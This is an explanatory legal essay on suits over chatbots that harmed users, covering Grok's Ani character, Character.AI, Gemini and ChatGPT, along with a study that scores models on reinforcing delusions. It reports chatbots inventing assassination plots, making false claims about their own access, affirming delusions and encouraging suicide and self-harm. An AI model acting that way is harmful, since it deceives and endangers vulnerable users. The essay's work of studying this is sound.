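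A warning also seems to come from an ally, whereas a threat gives its target a reason for doubt because the sender gains by being believed. Ani had been Hourican's companion through a bereavement, and it claimed that the killers' employer wanted to shut Ani down too. To Hourican, doubting the warning would have meant abandoning a friend who was also in danger.

A person who is threatened can often avoid harm by doing what the threat demands. Bing's chatbot asked von Hagen not to hack it again, and a person who believed the threat could have complied. A person who believes that killers are coming has nobody to bargain with and can only hide, run, call for help or fight. Deleting the app would silence a chatbot that made threats, but it would not stop the supposed killers, and the user would lose their only source of information about them.

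A false warning can also be hard to disprove. Someone who believes it can decide that the attackers are late if nobody is in the street at 3 am, or that they are skilled if the police find nothing. Ani's claim that the killers would fake a suicide gave a reason to distrust any later official finding.

These arguments about how the two kinds of message work are not based on experiments, and they will not hold for everyone. Most people would probably have laughed or closed the app if they had received Ani's last warning without the two weeks of conversation before it. A direct threat could be worse if it came from an agent with access to the person's email and files.

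The BBC's investigation also covers Taka, a neurologist in Japan whose name it changed. He says that on a train he thought there was a bomb in his backpack, and that ChatGPT confirmed it. He left the bag in a toilet at Tokyo Station and alerted the police, who found nothing. The chat logs he shared do not cover the train journey, so the evidence for what ChatGPT told him is weaker than Hourican's recordings. His delusions continued after he stopped using ChatGPT. He later attacked his wife, and he spent two months in hospital after his arrest.

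### Five models and one fictional user

In *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026), Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues tested how chatbots respond to a user who is losing touch with reality. The researchers, mostly at the City University of New York and King's College London, invented a user called Lee, who is depressed and withdrawn and comes to believe the world is a computer simulation. In September 2025, one researcher played Lee in a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5.0 Instant, a version of ChatGPT. By the end, the chatbot had taken the name Anima and claimed to be conscious.

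The team then gave this conversation to five other models as if each had generated the chatbot's side itself. Each model answered 12 test messages in three conditions: with no earlier conversation, with the first 50 turns and with all 116. It answered four more messages with the full conversation only. The messages covered situations such as stopping medication, cutting off family and hiding beliefs from a psychiatrist.

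Human raters scored 195 of the 200 answers from 0 to 3 on several measures, without knowing which model had produced each answer. The risk score averages the ratings for accepting the delusion, adding to it, advising the user to act on it and making misleading claims about the AI itself. The safety score averages the ratings for challenging the delusion, showing concern, calming the user and referring them to outside help.

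| Model | Risk | Safety | Effect of a longer conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | No significant change |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | Risk rose |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 | Risk rose and safety fell |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | Safety rose |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | Risk fell and safety rose |

Grok had the highest risk score, but the study does not establish that it was riskier than Gemini or GPT-4o. The differences between the top three models and the bottom two were statistically significant, but the differences within each group were not.

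Longer conversations made some models riskier and others safer. GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no earlier conversation to 2.12 with all of it, and Gemini's rose from 0.90 to 2.08. GPT-5.2's safety score rose from 1.71 to 2.71 after 50 turns, because the model treated what Lee had said earlier as signs of illness. Claude often stopped the story, admitted that it had gone along with it, and urged Lee to contact someone. A long conversation is therefore not dangerous in itself, and Microsoft's limit on turns would have prevented some of the safest answers in this study.

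Grok's risk score was already 1.65 with no conversation history, and the later rise narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). When Lee wrote in a first message that his reflection was a malevolent being, Grok told him it was a haunting and prescribed a ritual. In its written reasoning, Grok sometimes noted that the user seemed to be role-playing, but it never asked him whether he was. The researchers had given Grok no special instructions, so its habit of matching the user's style cannot have come only from the instructions that xAI blamed in July.

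One of the risk measures, adding new material to the delusion, closely resembles what happened to Hourican. Grok scored 2.08 on it, against 1.44 for GPT-4o and 0.05 for GPT-5.2. Ani agreed that someone was watching Hourican and also supplied the names, the company and the drone's call sign.

The study is still only indirect evidence about Hourican. It used one fictional user with one delusion, and usually one answer per test. The team reached Grok through a developer interface, not the Ani character, and Grok 4.1 Fast came out three months after his crisis. No real person took part, so the BBC overstates the result when it says the study found Grok the most likely to lead to delusion. The longer conversations also contained more extreme material, so the study does not show the effect of length alone.

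*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) tested 15 models on a fixed script of 30 messages. It criticises Nicholls and colleagues for using only five models and a less controlled script, and for not making AI itself an object of the delusion. The last criticism seems unfair, since Lee came to believe that Anima was conscious. *SimAI* (2026) applied the same scoring to conversations with 42 simulated users and also found GPT-4o the riskiest of three models and Claude Opus 4.5 the safest, with Gemini 3 Pro in between. It did not test Grok.

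*DelusionEval* (2026) is more realistic because it used the conversation histories of 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm. Grok 4.20, a newer model, endorsed delusions at a rate of 62 percent, compared with 32 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 12 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. It misrepresented its own abilities at a rate of 66 percent, compared with 37 percent for Gemini and 19 percent for Claude. Ani's claim to have read xAI's meeting logs was probably this kind of misrepresentation.

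### Whether a safer Ani was possible in August 2025

Nicholls told 404 Media (*Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*) that the safer models are evidence of "technological feasibility", which would support a design-defect claim. This argument is weaker in Hourican's case because the two safe models came out in November and December 2025. GPT-5.0 Instant, which helped build Lee's delusion, was a leading model in September. *DelusionEval* found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was also available that summer, endorsed delusions almost as often as Grok 4.20. xAI could argue that nobody had solved the problem in August.

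That would not be a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two coal barges sank in a storm while being towed by tugboats without working radios, and Judge Learned Hand held that a whole industry may be careless. xAI could also have taken some precautions without a better model, such as telling Ani never to claim access to company records, or having a second program look for statements that someone was about to kill the user.

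Role-play makes such a filter harder to design, because a user who has asked for a thriller may want that sentence. Nicholls and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could ask whether the user is role-playing, but consider this an incomplete solution. A filter could also treat the names of real people and local companies as a sign that a story is no longer harmless fiction.

What xAI knew by August is less clear. The July posts had shown how far Grok would go along with hostile users, but they came from a different product, and xAI had traced them to code outside the model. OpenAI's rollback had publicly shown that an overly agreeable chatbot could reinforce harmful emotions. Neither event gave xAI specific notice that Ani would invent assassins.

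xAI did deliberately give its characters extreme personalities. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* found that one of them, a conspiracy theorist, had instructions to convince users of ideas such as a secret global cabal. That character was not Ani, so the instructions do not explain what Hourican heard. They do make it harder for xAI to say that it never imagined a user believing such stories.

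### Grief, vulnerability and the product's contribution

Hourican was grieving, lived alone and occasionally smoked cannabis, though he says he had recently cut back. The drone and the locked phone would have unsettled many people. But Hourican had no history of delusions, mania or psychosis, and his beliefs closely followed what Ani told him.

The psychiatric evidence does not show how much each of these contributed. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) notes that "AI psychosis" is not a recognised diagnosis and that researchers have observed an association but have not established a cause. Nicholls and colleagues cite an OpenAI estimate that 0.07 percent of weekly ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Among 900 million users that would be about 630,000 people, but many of them would have been ill without a chatbot. The BBC's 14 interviews do not establish a cause either,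 because the BBC chose the interviewees for having had delusions.

People had delusions about technology long before chatbots existed. Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* mentions people who believed that radios were listening to them or that satellites were spying on them. The psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin, who co-wrote the study with Lee, says there that chatbots differ because they are interactive. If a frightened man suspects that a drone is following him, a chatbot can tell him who sent it, which a radio could not do.

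A user and a chatbot can also build up each other's false beliefs, a process that *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) models using the chat logs of people with delusional thinking. To apply this model to Hourican, an expert would need his side of the conversation as well as Ani's. If he had proposed the surveillance plot and Ani had played along, xAI would still share responsibility, but less than if Ani had introduced the plot unprompted. The BBC's account suggests that Ani introduced it.

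Ani almost certainly caused him to go outside with a hammer that night, since it told him that killers were coming and that he had to act. It is much harder to say whether Ani caused any illness, because he might have developed some other delusion that month without it. His recovery after reading about similar cases suggests that the belief depended heavily on the conversations, whereas Taka's delusions continued without them.

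### The rule that a wrongdoer takes the victim as found

Common-law courts hold a careless defendant liable for the full harm even when the victim was unusually fragile. In *Vosburg v. Putney* (1891), a schoolboy lightly kicked a classmate whose leg was already injured. The classmate lost the use of the leg, and the boy was liable for all of the harm, although he could not have foreseen it.

The rule covers mental illness too. In *Steinhauser v. Hertz* (1970), a 14-year-old girl developed schizophrenia after a car crash in which she was not physically hurt. A jury found for the defendants, but a federal appeals court ordered a new trial so that a jury could properly consider whether the crash had triggered an illness she was already prone to. The court added that damages should be lower if she would probably have become ill anyway. By the same reasoning, Hourican's grief would not excuse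 xAI, but evidence that he was already close to a breakdown could reduce what it owed him.

The rule only determines how much a liable defendant pays, so Hourican would first have to show that xAI was careless and that the law protects people from this kind of harm. xAI could argue that an ordinary person would never have believed Ani. That argument is weaker if a court considers the two weeks in which Ani won his trust and gave him names to check, rather than only the last warning. A company should not escape liability because a user was credulous if its own product made the user more credulous.

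The British case *Page v Smith* (1995) might help Hourican. A man walked away unhurt from a car crash, but his chronic fatigue syndrome returned. The House of Lords held that the other driver could be liable because physical injury had been foreseeable, even though none occurred and a sturdier person might not have fallen ill. Courts in Northern Ireland usually follow such decisions. Hourican could argue that telling a man to act before killers arrive foreseeably puts him in physical danger, since he might attack a stranger or confront the police. He would still need to prove that he had a recognised psychiatric illness, because British courts do not compensate fear alone. The Gavalas suit against Google does not have that difficulty, because it concerns a death.

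If Hourican had injured a stranger sitting in a van outside his house, the stranger would have had a simpler claim. Hourican would probably have been liable for swinging the hammer, and a court would then have had to decide whether xAI should pay part of the damages because its product had told him to act.

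## Character.AI in court and the product-liability question

In lawsuits over suicides, American courts have begun to consider what chatbot companies owe their users. One of the earliest rulings concerns the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who used Character.AI, an app on which people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities or teachers. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. The order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, recounts the facts as she alleged them.

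Sewell downloaded the app in April 2023, when app stores rated it suitable for children 12 and over. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, especially Daenerys Targaryen, and wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without her. He became withdrawn and left his school basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and told the Daenerys character that he could "come home" to her right away. It encouraged him, and he killed himself moments later.

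In the messages quoted in the order, the character said it loved him and asked him to stay faithful to it. This is coercive pressure at most, and none of the messages threatens him. The case still matters for threatening output because the judge had to decide whether a company can be liable at all for what its chatbot generates.

### Which claims survived

Character Technologies and the other defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the lawsuit. At this stage a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would support a valid claim. In May 2025 Conway dismissed one claim and let the others go ahead.

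| Claim | Result | Conway's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Strict product liability | Went ahead | The app is a product as far as the claim concerns its design |
| Negligence | Went ahead | Releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control |
| Failure to warn | Went ahead | Garcia says she would have kept her son off the app had she known the danger |
| Negligence per se (carelessness shown by breaking a safety law) | Went ahead | Neither side properly explained whether the sexual chats broke a Florida law protecting children |
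| Deceptive and unfair trade practices | Went ahead | Characters insisted that they were real people, and Sewell allegedly believed them |
| Unjust enrichment | Went ahead | The defendants allegedly took fees and personal data, perhaps without giving enough in return |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Dismissed | The conduct involved no physical contact and was not directed at Garcia, who was not present |

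A wrongful-death claim also went ahead, without separate analysis.

The negligence ruling depended on whether the defendants owed Sewell a duty. Garcia argued that they controlled the app and aimed it at minors, so they were responsible for him much as a hospital is for a patient in its custody. Conway found no legal authority for that argument. She relied instead on a Florida rule that anyone who creates a general, foreseeable risk of harming others must take precautions against it. That is a broader duty than most states recognise when the only harm is distress.

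Conway rejected the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress for two reasons. She wrote that outrageous conduct under Florida law "typically requires offensive physical contact", and that all of Sewell's conversations took place on electronic devices. This reasoning would defeat almost any Florida claim over a chatbot's threat. She also found that the conduct was directed at Sewell and not at his mother, which would not block a claim by someone who had received the message.

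Florida law may be less strict about physical contact than this suggests. In *Ford Motor Credit v. Sheehan* (1979), a state appeals court recognised such a claim by a debtor after someone working for his lender, trying to find him, phoned his mother and falsely told her that his children had been in a serious car accident. That was a false warning in the sense used here, and it involved no physical contact. But the caller intended to deceive, and a claimant could rarely prove the same of a company whose chatbot invented a similar story.

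### Google's share of the responsibility

Google argued that it could not be liable for Character.AI because it did not sell the app to the public. Garcia replied that Google had helped build it. Shazeer and De Freitas had developed the language model LaMDA at Google before they left to start their company. Google later supplied the computing power for the app and in August 2024 made a $2.7 billion deal that brought both men back.

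Under Florida law, the maker of a component is liable if the component itself was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker substantially participated in building it into a product that became defective as a result. Conway held that Garcia had alleged enough to meet this test. She said Google would not be liable merely because Character Technologies used similar technology that Google had made public. This distinction would protect a company that only publishes research, but not necessarily one that adapts its model or computing services for a particular customer.

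Conway also let Garcia argue that Google had aided and abetted wrongdoing, which requires actual knowledge. Google employees had warned that people might read too much meaning into a language model's text, and Google had refused to release LaMDA to the public on safety grounds. If the allegations are true, Google's own research could be evidence against it. This gives companies a reason to do less safety research, although a company that looks for dangers and fixes them should be in a better position than one that never looks.

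### Separating the app's design from its words

American courts have generally refused to treat ideas and words as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people picked and ate mushrooms after consulting a mushroom encyclopedia, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court rejected their product-liability claim against the publisher. The court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools, like a compass. Other courts have rejected similar claims over violent video games and *Dungeons & Dragons*.

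To get around these cases, Conway relied on a Florida lawsuit against Lyft, the ride-hailing company. A person hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the app had distracted the driver, and the trial court treated the app as a product because the claim concerned how it worked, not any ideas it contained. By the same reasoning, Conway held that Character.AI was a product to the extent that Garcia complained of "defects in the Character A.I. app rather than ideas or expressions". The alleged design defects were the lack of age checks, the lack of a way to report problems, users' inability to exclude indecent content, and the decision to give characters human mannerisms. Sexual messages and remarks about suicide counted as expression.

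The line is clearest for age checks, which control who can use the app and work the same way whatever the characters write. It is much less clear for mannerisms such as "Uhm" and "Heh", because those are words. In a video game, writers compose a villain's lines and engineers build the controls, but training a language model shapes both what it writes and how it behaves. A claimant can therefore attribute almost any offensive sentence to a design choice. Conway accepted a version of this argument when she wrote that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged defects. A later court could reasonably require a closer connection between a particular defect and the injury.

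Someone suing over a threat would therefore do better to base the claim on a missing safeguard. They could argue, for instance, that Gemini should have checked its reply before displaying "Please die", or that Replika should have stopped when a user told it to.

### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

All the defendants argued that the First Amendment barred the whole lawsuit. Conway agreed that Character Technologies could rely on its users' right to receive speech. She compared the company to the beer vendor in *Craig v. Boren* (1976), whom the Supreme Court had allowed to defend the rights of young men who wanted to buy beer. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech.

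Conway objected that the defendants had compared the chatbot to video-game characters and social media without explaining what they had in common. Courts protect games because games communicate ideas. Conway also drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Barrett asked whether a human being with free-speech rights makes any expressive choice when a social media company lets a language model decide which posts are hateful. Conway thought Character.AI's output resembled this case.

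The free-speech group FIRE calls this "only a cursory analysis" on its page about the case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) argues for an immediate appeal on the grounds that early decisions about a new medium can shape the law for years and that delay would discourage lawful expression. FIRE has a point about the reasoning, because if the rights belong to the users who read the text, it is odd for those rights to depend on whether a human at the company chose the words. A person can learn from a chatbot's explanation of Plato even though nobody at the company wrote it.

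The argument from users' rights is weaker when the output is a threat, because the company would be asserting a right to receive the message against the user who received it and did not want it. The company could still argue on behalf of other users, such as people writing thrillers, and a court could consider their interests when deciding which safeguards are reasonable.

### The Texas suit and the settlement

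In December 2024, two families filed a similar suit in Texas. One child, a 17-year-old boy with autism, had complained to a Character.AI chatbot about his parents' limits on his phone use. According to the complaint, the chatbot replied that it was sometimes not surprised to read about children who kill their parents after years of abuse, and that it had no hope for his parents. The suit also alleged that he had harmed himself and become violent towards his parents. The other child, an 11-year-old girl, had allegedly encountered sexual content.

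The message about killing put the boy's parents at risk and was not a threat to the boy himself. The parents were not taking part in the conversation, just as Stancil had not asked Grok for the posts about attacking him. They may still be able to sue. A Florida decision that Conway cites extends strict product liability to bystanders whom a defective product foreseeably injures, and other states have similar rules. But the parents would have to show that the message contributed to the violence, which would be hard if the family had already been fighting about the phone.

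No court decided whether the allegations in Florida or Texas were true. In January 2026, Google and Character Technologies agreed in principle to settle several lawsuits by families, including some in both states. The filings contained no admission of liability, according to Fortune (2026). A settlement binds only the people who agree to it and sets no precedent. These settlements leave open whether the app was defective, whether it caused Sewell's death, and whether an appeals court would have accepted Conway's view of speech.

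Lawyers elsewhere can still cite her order, though other courts don't have to follow it. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman warns that early wins like this may give claimants false hope. He also considers the opposite possibility, that such lawsuits could overwhelm the AI industry. False hope is the more immediate concern, because a claimant who gets past a motion to dismiss still has to prove the facts that the judge assumed.

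### Jonathan Gavalas and the imaginary war

Google soon faced a lawsuit over its own chatbot. Joel Gavalas sued the company and its parent, Alphabet, on 4 March 2026 over the death of his son Jonathan, a 36-year-old in Florida. AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC* records that he filed the suit in federal court in Northern California. Of these cases, Gavalas's is the closest to Hourican's because it combines a supposed conspiracy with instructions to act.

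Gavalas began using Gemini in August 2025. According to the complaint, as described in ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man's death by suicide and 'mass casualty' attempt*, the chatbot convinced him that it was a conscious superintelligence, that they were in love, and that he had to lead a war to free it. It allegedly told him that he was under federal investigation and that his father was a "foreign intelligence asset". O'Brien (2026) reports for the Associated Press that Gemini allegedly sent him to cause a "catastrophic accident" near Miami's main airport, one that would leave no witnesses or records. After the mission failed, it allegedly urged him to kill himself, and he died on 2 October.

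If this account is accurate, the false warnings frightened Gavalas, and the claim about his father would also have given him a reason to distrust someone who could have told him the story was untrue. Ani's warning to Hourican similarly cast doubt on any later finding of suicide, but it did not turn him against a close relative.

The suit alleges design defect, failure to warn and negligence, according to *Google sued for Gemini's alleged role in wrongful death of Jonathan Gavalas* (2026), a post on the AI litigation blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World. The design claim is that Google built Gemini never to break character and to put immersion in the story ahead of the user's safety. The family wants damages and a court order requiring Google to add safety features around suicide.

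Google replies that the conversations were part of a long fantasy role-play, according to Enterprise AI World's *Google Gemini Faces First Wrongful Death Lawsuit*. A spokesperson quoted in Insurance Business' *Google sued over killer AI claims* said that Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline "many times".

The strength of these answers should be clear from the chat logs. If Gavalas wrote that he was playing a game, Google's case improves considerably. The hotline messages could help either side. They show that Google had safeguards, but if Gemini returned to the story after each one, they also show that the system had detected distress and carried on. The reminder that Gemini was an AI seems of little use in this case because it didn't contradict Gavalas's alleged belief that he was rescuing a conscious AI. A useful warning would have been that the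 missions, the investigation and the romance were invented.

### Did earlier incidents put Google on notice?

Gadget Review's *Father Sues Google, Claiming Gemini Replaced Reality for Son* lists among its main points that Google deployed Gemini despite knowing that in 2024 it had told users to die, presumably a reference to the message to Reddy. The article is weak evidence that the complaint itself makes this argument, and other coverage of the lawsuit is unclear on this point.

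Reddy's experience would be only partly relevant. It showed Google that Gemini could tell a user to die and that its filters could miss such a message. But Reddy received a single unprovoked message in a homework conversation, whereas Gavalas allegedly spent weeks in an elaborate story. Google could argue that fixing the first problem would not have revealed the second.

The Garcia lawsuit is better evidence of notice. By the time Gavalas started using Gemini, Google had been a defendant for months in a case about a user who became attached to a chatbot and died. Conway's order had described the alleged mechanism in detail, including the concern that people read too much meaning into a model's words. A complaint does not prove a danger exists, but a reasonable company that received one would check whether its own chatbot had the same fault.

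### What courts decided in 2026

No court appears to have published a ruling on whether Gavalas's claims are legally valid. Most other injury suits are against OpenAI, and the known 2026 orders in those cases are largely procedural.

On 3 February, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court granted a petition to coordinate 12 California cases against OpenAI, so that one judge would hear them. The court's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists the cases. Murphy paused them until the court assigned a trial judge, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Not all of the cases concern deaths. The claimants' motion, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), discusses eight cases and identifies five as wrongful-death claims.

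On 13 April, the federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to halt *Lyons v. OpenAI*. Stein-Erik Soelberg had killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT reinforced his delusions. OpenAI argued that a lawsuit in state court already covered the matter. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), Seeborg disagreed because the state case centres on the killing of Adams and the federal case on Soelberg's suicide. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that he "allowed claims" to proceed, but he ruled only on whether two courts could hear related cases at once. He did not decide whether ChatGPT was a product or whether OpenAI had been negligent.

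A third dispute concerns the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband. In September 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known what he intended and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports her response that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct.

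Courts are also hearing defamation cases over AI statements, though these concern reputation instead of psychological injury. In July a Delaware judge ruled on Google's motion to dismiss a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over its AI's statements about him. Claims Journal (2026) reports that she left several novel questions for later, including his allegation that Google had deliberately built bias against him into the model. Starbuck said he had learned of the bias from the chatbot itself.

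No order in the injury cases has established that a chatbot's maker is liable. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) describes the question as still unsettled on 1 December. The number of lawsuits is growing quickly. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) counted eight new suits by states and five by private claimants in one October week, though not all of them concern injuries.

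### Software as a service, and Section 230

OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a software-based service in its court filings, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). Strict product liability applies only to products, so a court that accepted this description would reject strict liability claims. The Chinese court in Liang's case also classified a chatbot as a service, so he had to prove fault. An American claimant could still sue for negligence, which applies to services, but would also have to prove fault. That would make a case harder to win, though perhaps not much harder for design defects, where strict liability is already close to negligence.

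OpenAI also relies on Section 230, which protects online services only for information that someone else provided. A chatbot company can argue that its model only rearranges text from its training data in response to a user's prompt. But the statute counts a company as a provider of information if it is responsible even "in part" for creating or developing it. Gemini generated its message to Reddy itself, rather than displaying a threat that someone else had written, as a search engine might.

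Character.AI is a harder case because users can design their own characters. A user who writes instructions for a cruel character and shares it has supplied some of the content. However, Garcia alleged that such characters depended mainly on the company's training data and programming. Section 230 might protect the company from a claim about the user's instructions but not from one about the replies. Conway's order does not discuss the statute. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) finds that many early chatbot disputes do not depend on Section 230.

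### Blaming the user, and suicide as a separate cause

Companies also argue that the user misused the product. In the lawsuit over Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, OpenAI argued that he had broken its terms by using it without parental consent and by getting around its protections. Misuse is a strong defence when nobody could have expected it, but it is easy to foresee that a teenager will confide in a chatbot or say that his questions are for a story. A court might still reduce damages if a user deliberately defeated a safeguard, but it would probably expect less of a child in crisis than of an adult testing the system.

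Another defence is that the death resulted from the person's own decision. Common-law courts traditionally treated suicide as an *intervening cause*, a later event that breaks the causal link between a defendant's carelessness and the harm. Exceptions include cases where the defendant had custody of the person or caused the mental illness that led to the death.

The best reply is that a company cannot use an event to escape liability if the risk of that event was what made its conduct careless. A pharmacist who forgets to lock up dangerous drugs on a psychiatric ward can hardly use the fact that a patient took them as a defence. Conway accepted a similar argument at an early stage when she based the duty on foreseeable risk. The facts of a case can strengthen this argument. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) recounts the case of Zane Shamblin, who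 told ChatGPT that it was time to end his life. The chatbot allegedly answered with an affectionate farewell. OpenAI would find it harder to call his decision independent of a conversation like that than if he had only asked for help with an essay.

Claimants must show that a safer chatbot would probably have made a difference. Many people who die by suicide were ill long before they used a chatbot, and a judge can't assume that a refusal or a hotline number would have saved them. Medical records and complete chat logs are likely to matter more at trial than the most shocking excerpt in a complaint.

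### A threat that causes only fear

A person who is frightened by a chatbot but otherwise unharmed avoids some of these problems. The fear comes directly from reading the message, with no suicide or shooting in between. If the user was asking about homework, the company will struggle to allege misuse. The difficulty is the injury itself. Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026), written for the defence side, names injury as one of the traditional limits on such claims.

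Strict product liability describes the fault well. Raine's parents argue that ChatGPT was defective because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, a standard that many states use. The Gemini message would seem to fail that standard too, since hardly anyone expects a homework assistant to tell them to die. But Florida's version of strict liability covers only physical harm to a person or their property, so the student who received the message would lose there even with convincing proof of a defect. A failure-to-warn claim has the same limit. The student would also have to explain how a warning would have helped, since a notice that Gemini occasionally produces such messages might have made this one less frightening but would not have prevented it.

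Intentional infliction of emotional distress covers fear directly, but it requires intent or recklessness, and *Garcia* shows that a court may also expect physical contact. A claim for unjust enrichment requires no injury and might recover a subscription fee, which for Character.AI was $9.99 a month. A refund would be fair to someone who paid for a friendly companion and received threats, but it would not cover the cost of treatment.

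That leaves negligence in the design of safeguards, which is the best fit in states that compensate serious distress without physical injury. Elsewhere, the limits on claims for distress alone would probably defeat it unless the fear had led to some bodily harm. If Hourican had broken his leg running into the street that night, his legal position would have been much stronger.

Sometimes a frightened person needs protection more than damages, and a court can order it before anyone is hurt. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, a San Francisco judge kept his account blocked and ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers his chat logs within days. She feared a real man, so the order does not show that a court would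 act on a threat invented by a chatbot. A similar order could still help someone like Hourican, who would want the logs preserved and the character shut off.

The coordinated cases in San Francisco may show how far negligence extends, because some of the claimants survived. One is Allan Brooks, a Canadian who says that ChatGPT convinced him over weeks that he had discovered mathematics capable of breaking internet security. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents claimants, announced further suits against OpenAI, including claims for mental-health harm. If the California courts allow such claims without proof of physical injury, the ruling will help frightened users more than *Garcia* did.

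## Kentucky's suit against Character.AI and consumer-protection law

A state can sue a company for mistreating consumers without identifying a user who has a lasting injury or proving that anyone meant what a chatbot wrote. Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, brought such a suit against Character Technologies and its founders, Shazeer and De Freitas, on 8 January 2026. It was the first state suit over chatbot harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026).

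### The messages Kentucky quotes

The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) first appeared with its key chat excerpts redacted, because the state had agreed to keep some of the company's documents confidential. Attorney General Coleman filed an unredacted version on 7 October. *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026) describes several examples, all from 2025. One chatbot allegedly called a user who felt bad about their appearance "ugly as hell" and "a whale". Its advice for losing 25 percent of their weight was "starve yourself for a week or two". Another allegedly encouraged a user who was thinking about cutting themselves.

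In March 2025 a user emailed the company's help centre about a chatbot that had turned aggressive, mocked them as a mentally ill kid and written, "You better throw yourself off the bridge". The help centre sent an automated reply saying it would look into the report, according to the complaint.

None of these passages is a direct threat. The insults and the remark about the bridge are abusive, but the chatbot sounded helpful when it encouraged cutting. The complaint also alleges coercive pressure, mainly by repeating messages from the Garcia lawsuit.

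These excerpts are probably more reliable than the screenshots in earlier cases. The state says it drew partly on records that Character Technologies had handed over, and it blacked out the chats along with other confidential material, so the company would find it hard to call them forgeries. But Horwitz notes that the circumstances of the chats are unclear. A user may have designed a cruel character, or a tester may have provoked one. The filing alleges that at least some of the users were children but does not give every user's age. A few examples cannot show how often such messages occurred.

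Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tried to reproduce the behaviour in October 2026 and could not. This is weak evidence either way, because the company had changed the app by then and one reporter's test would easily miss a rare fault.

### What the company promised and what it allegedly knew

Kentucky's complaint lists six sets of public statements about safety. In early 2024 the company's website said its product "should never produce responses that are likely to harm users or others". The site's list of banned content included anything "threatening, abusive, harassing, tortious, bullying, or excessively violent" and anything that glorified self-harm. Shazeer had said in January 2023 that the app would be very helpful to lonely or depressed people. In October 2025 the chief executive, Karandeep Anand, spoke of the need to "keep building the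 safest AI platform on the planet" for entertainment.

The state argues that the founders knew the risks. Besides LaMDA, Google had allegedly refused, because of safety concerns, to release Meena, an earlier chatbot that De Freitas helped develop. Asked in 2023 why Google had held LaMDA back, Shazeer said that large companies worry about products that can say anything. He said his own plan was to build Character.AI and "launch as fast as we can".

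This shows that Shazeer understood the general risk, but it is weak evidence that he expected a chatbot to tell someone to starve. The complaint cites a news investigation that found something much closer to the alleged message. In November 2024 a Futurism reporter, using an account with a stated age of 16, talked to a pro-anorexia Character.AI chatbot. The chatbot encouraged a diet of 900 to 1,200 calories a day with 60 to 90 minutes of hard exercise. A warning appeared only after the harmful exchange and did not end the conversation. If the report is right, the company had public notice of almost exactly this danger before 2025.

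Kentucky overreaches when it argues that effective safeguards would have prevented every chat quoted in its complaint. A filter could stop nearly all abusive messages and still miss some across a service with 20 million monthly users. The automated reply to the March email is more damaging to the company, unless a person later followed up. By then a user had told the company what its chatbot was writing, so it no longer had to predict or search for the fault.

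### Deception: comparing the promise with the product

Under the Federal Trade Commission's policy, which has influenced many state laws, a company's statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and matters to their choices. The company does not have to intend to mislead anyone. When a practice targets children, the Commission asks how an ordinary child would understand it.

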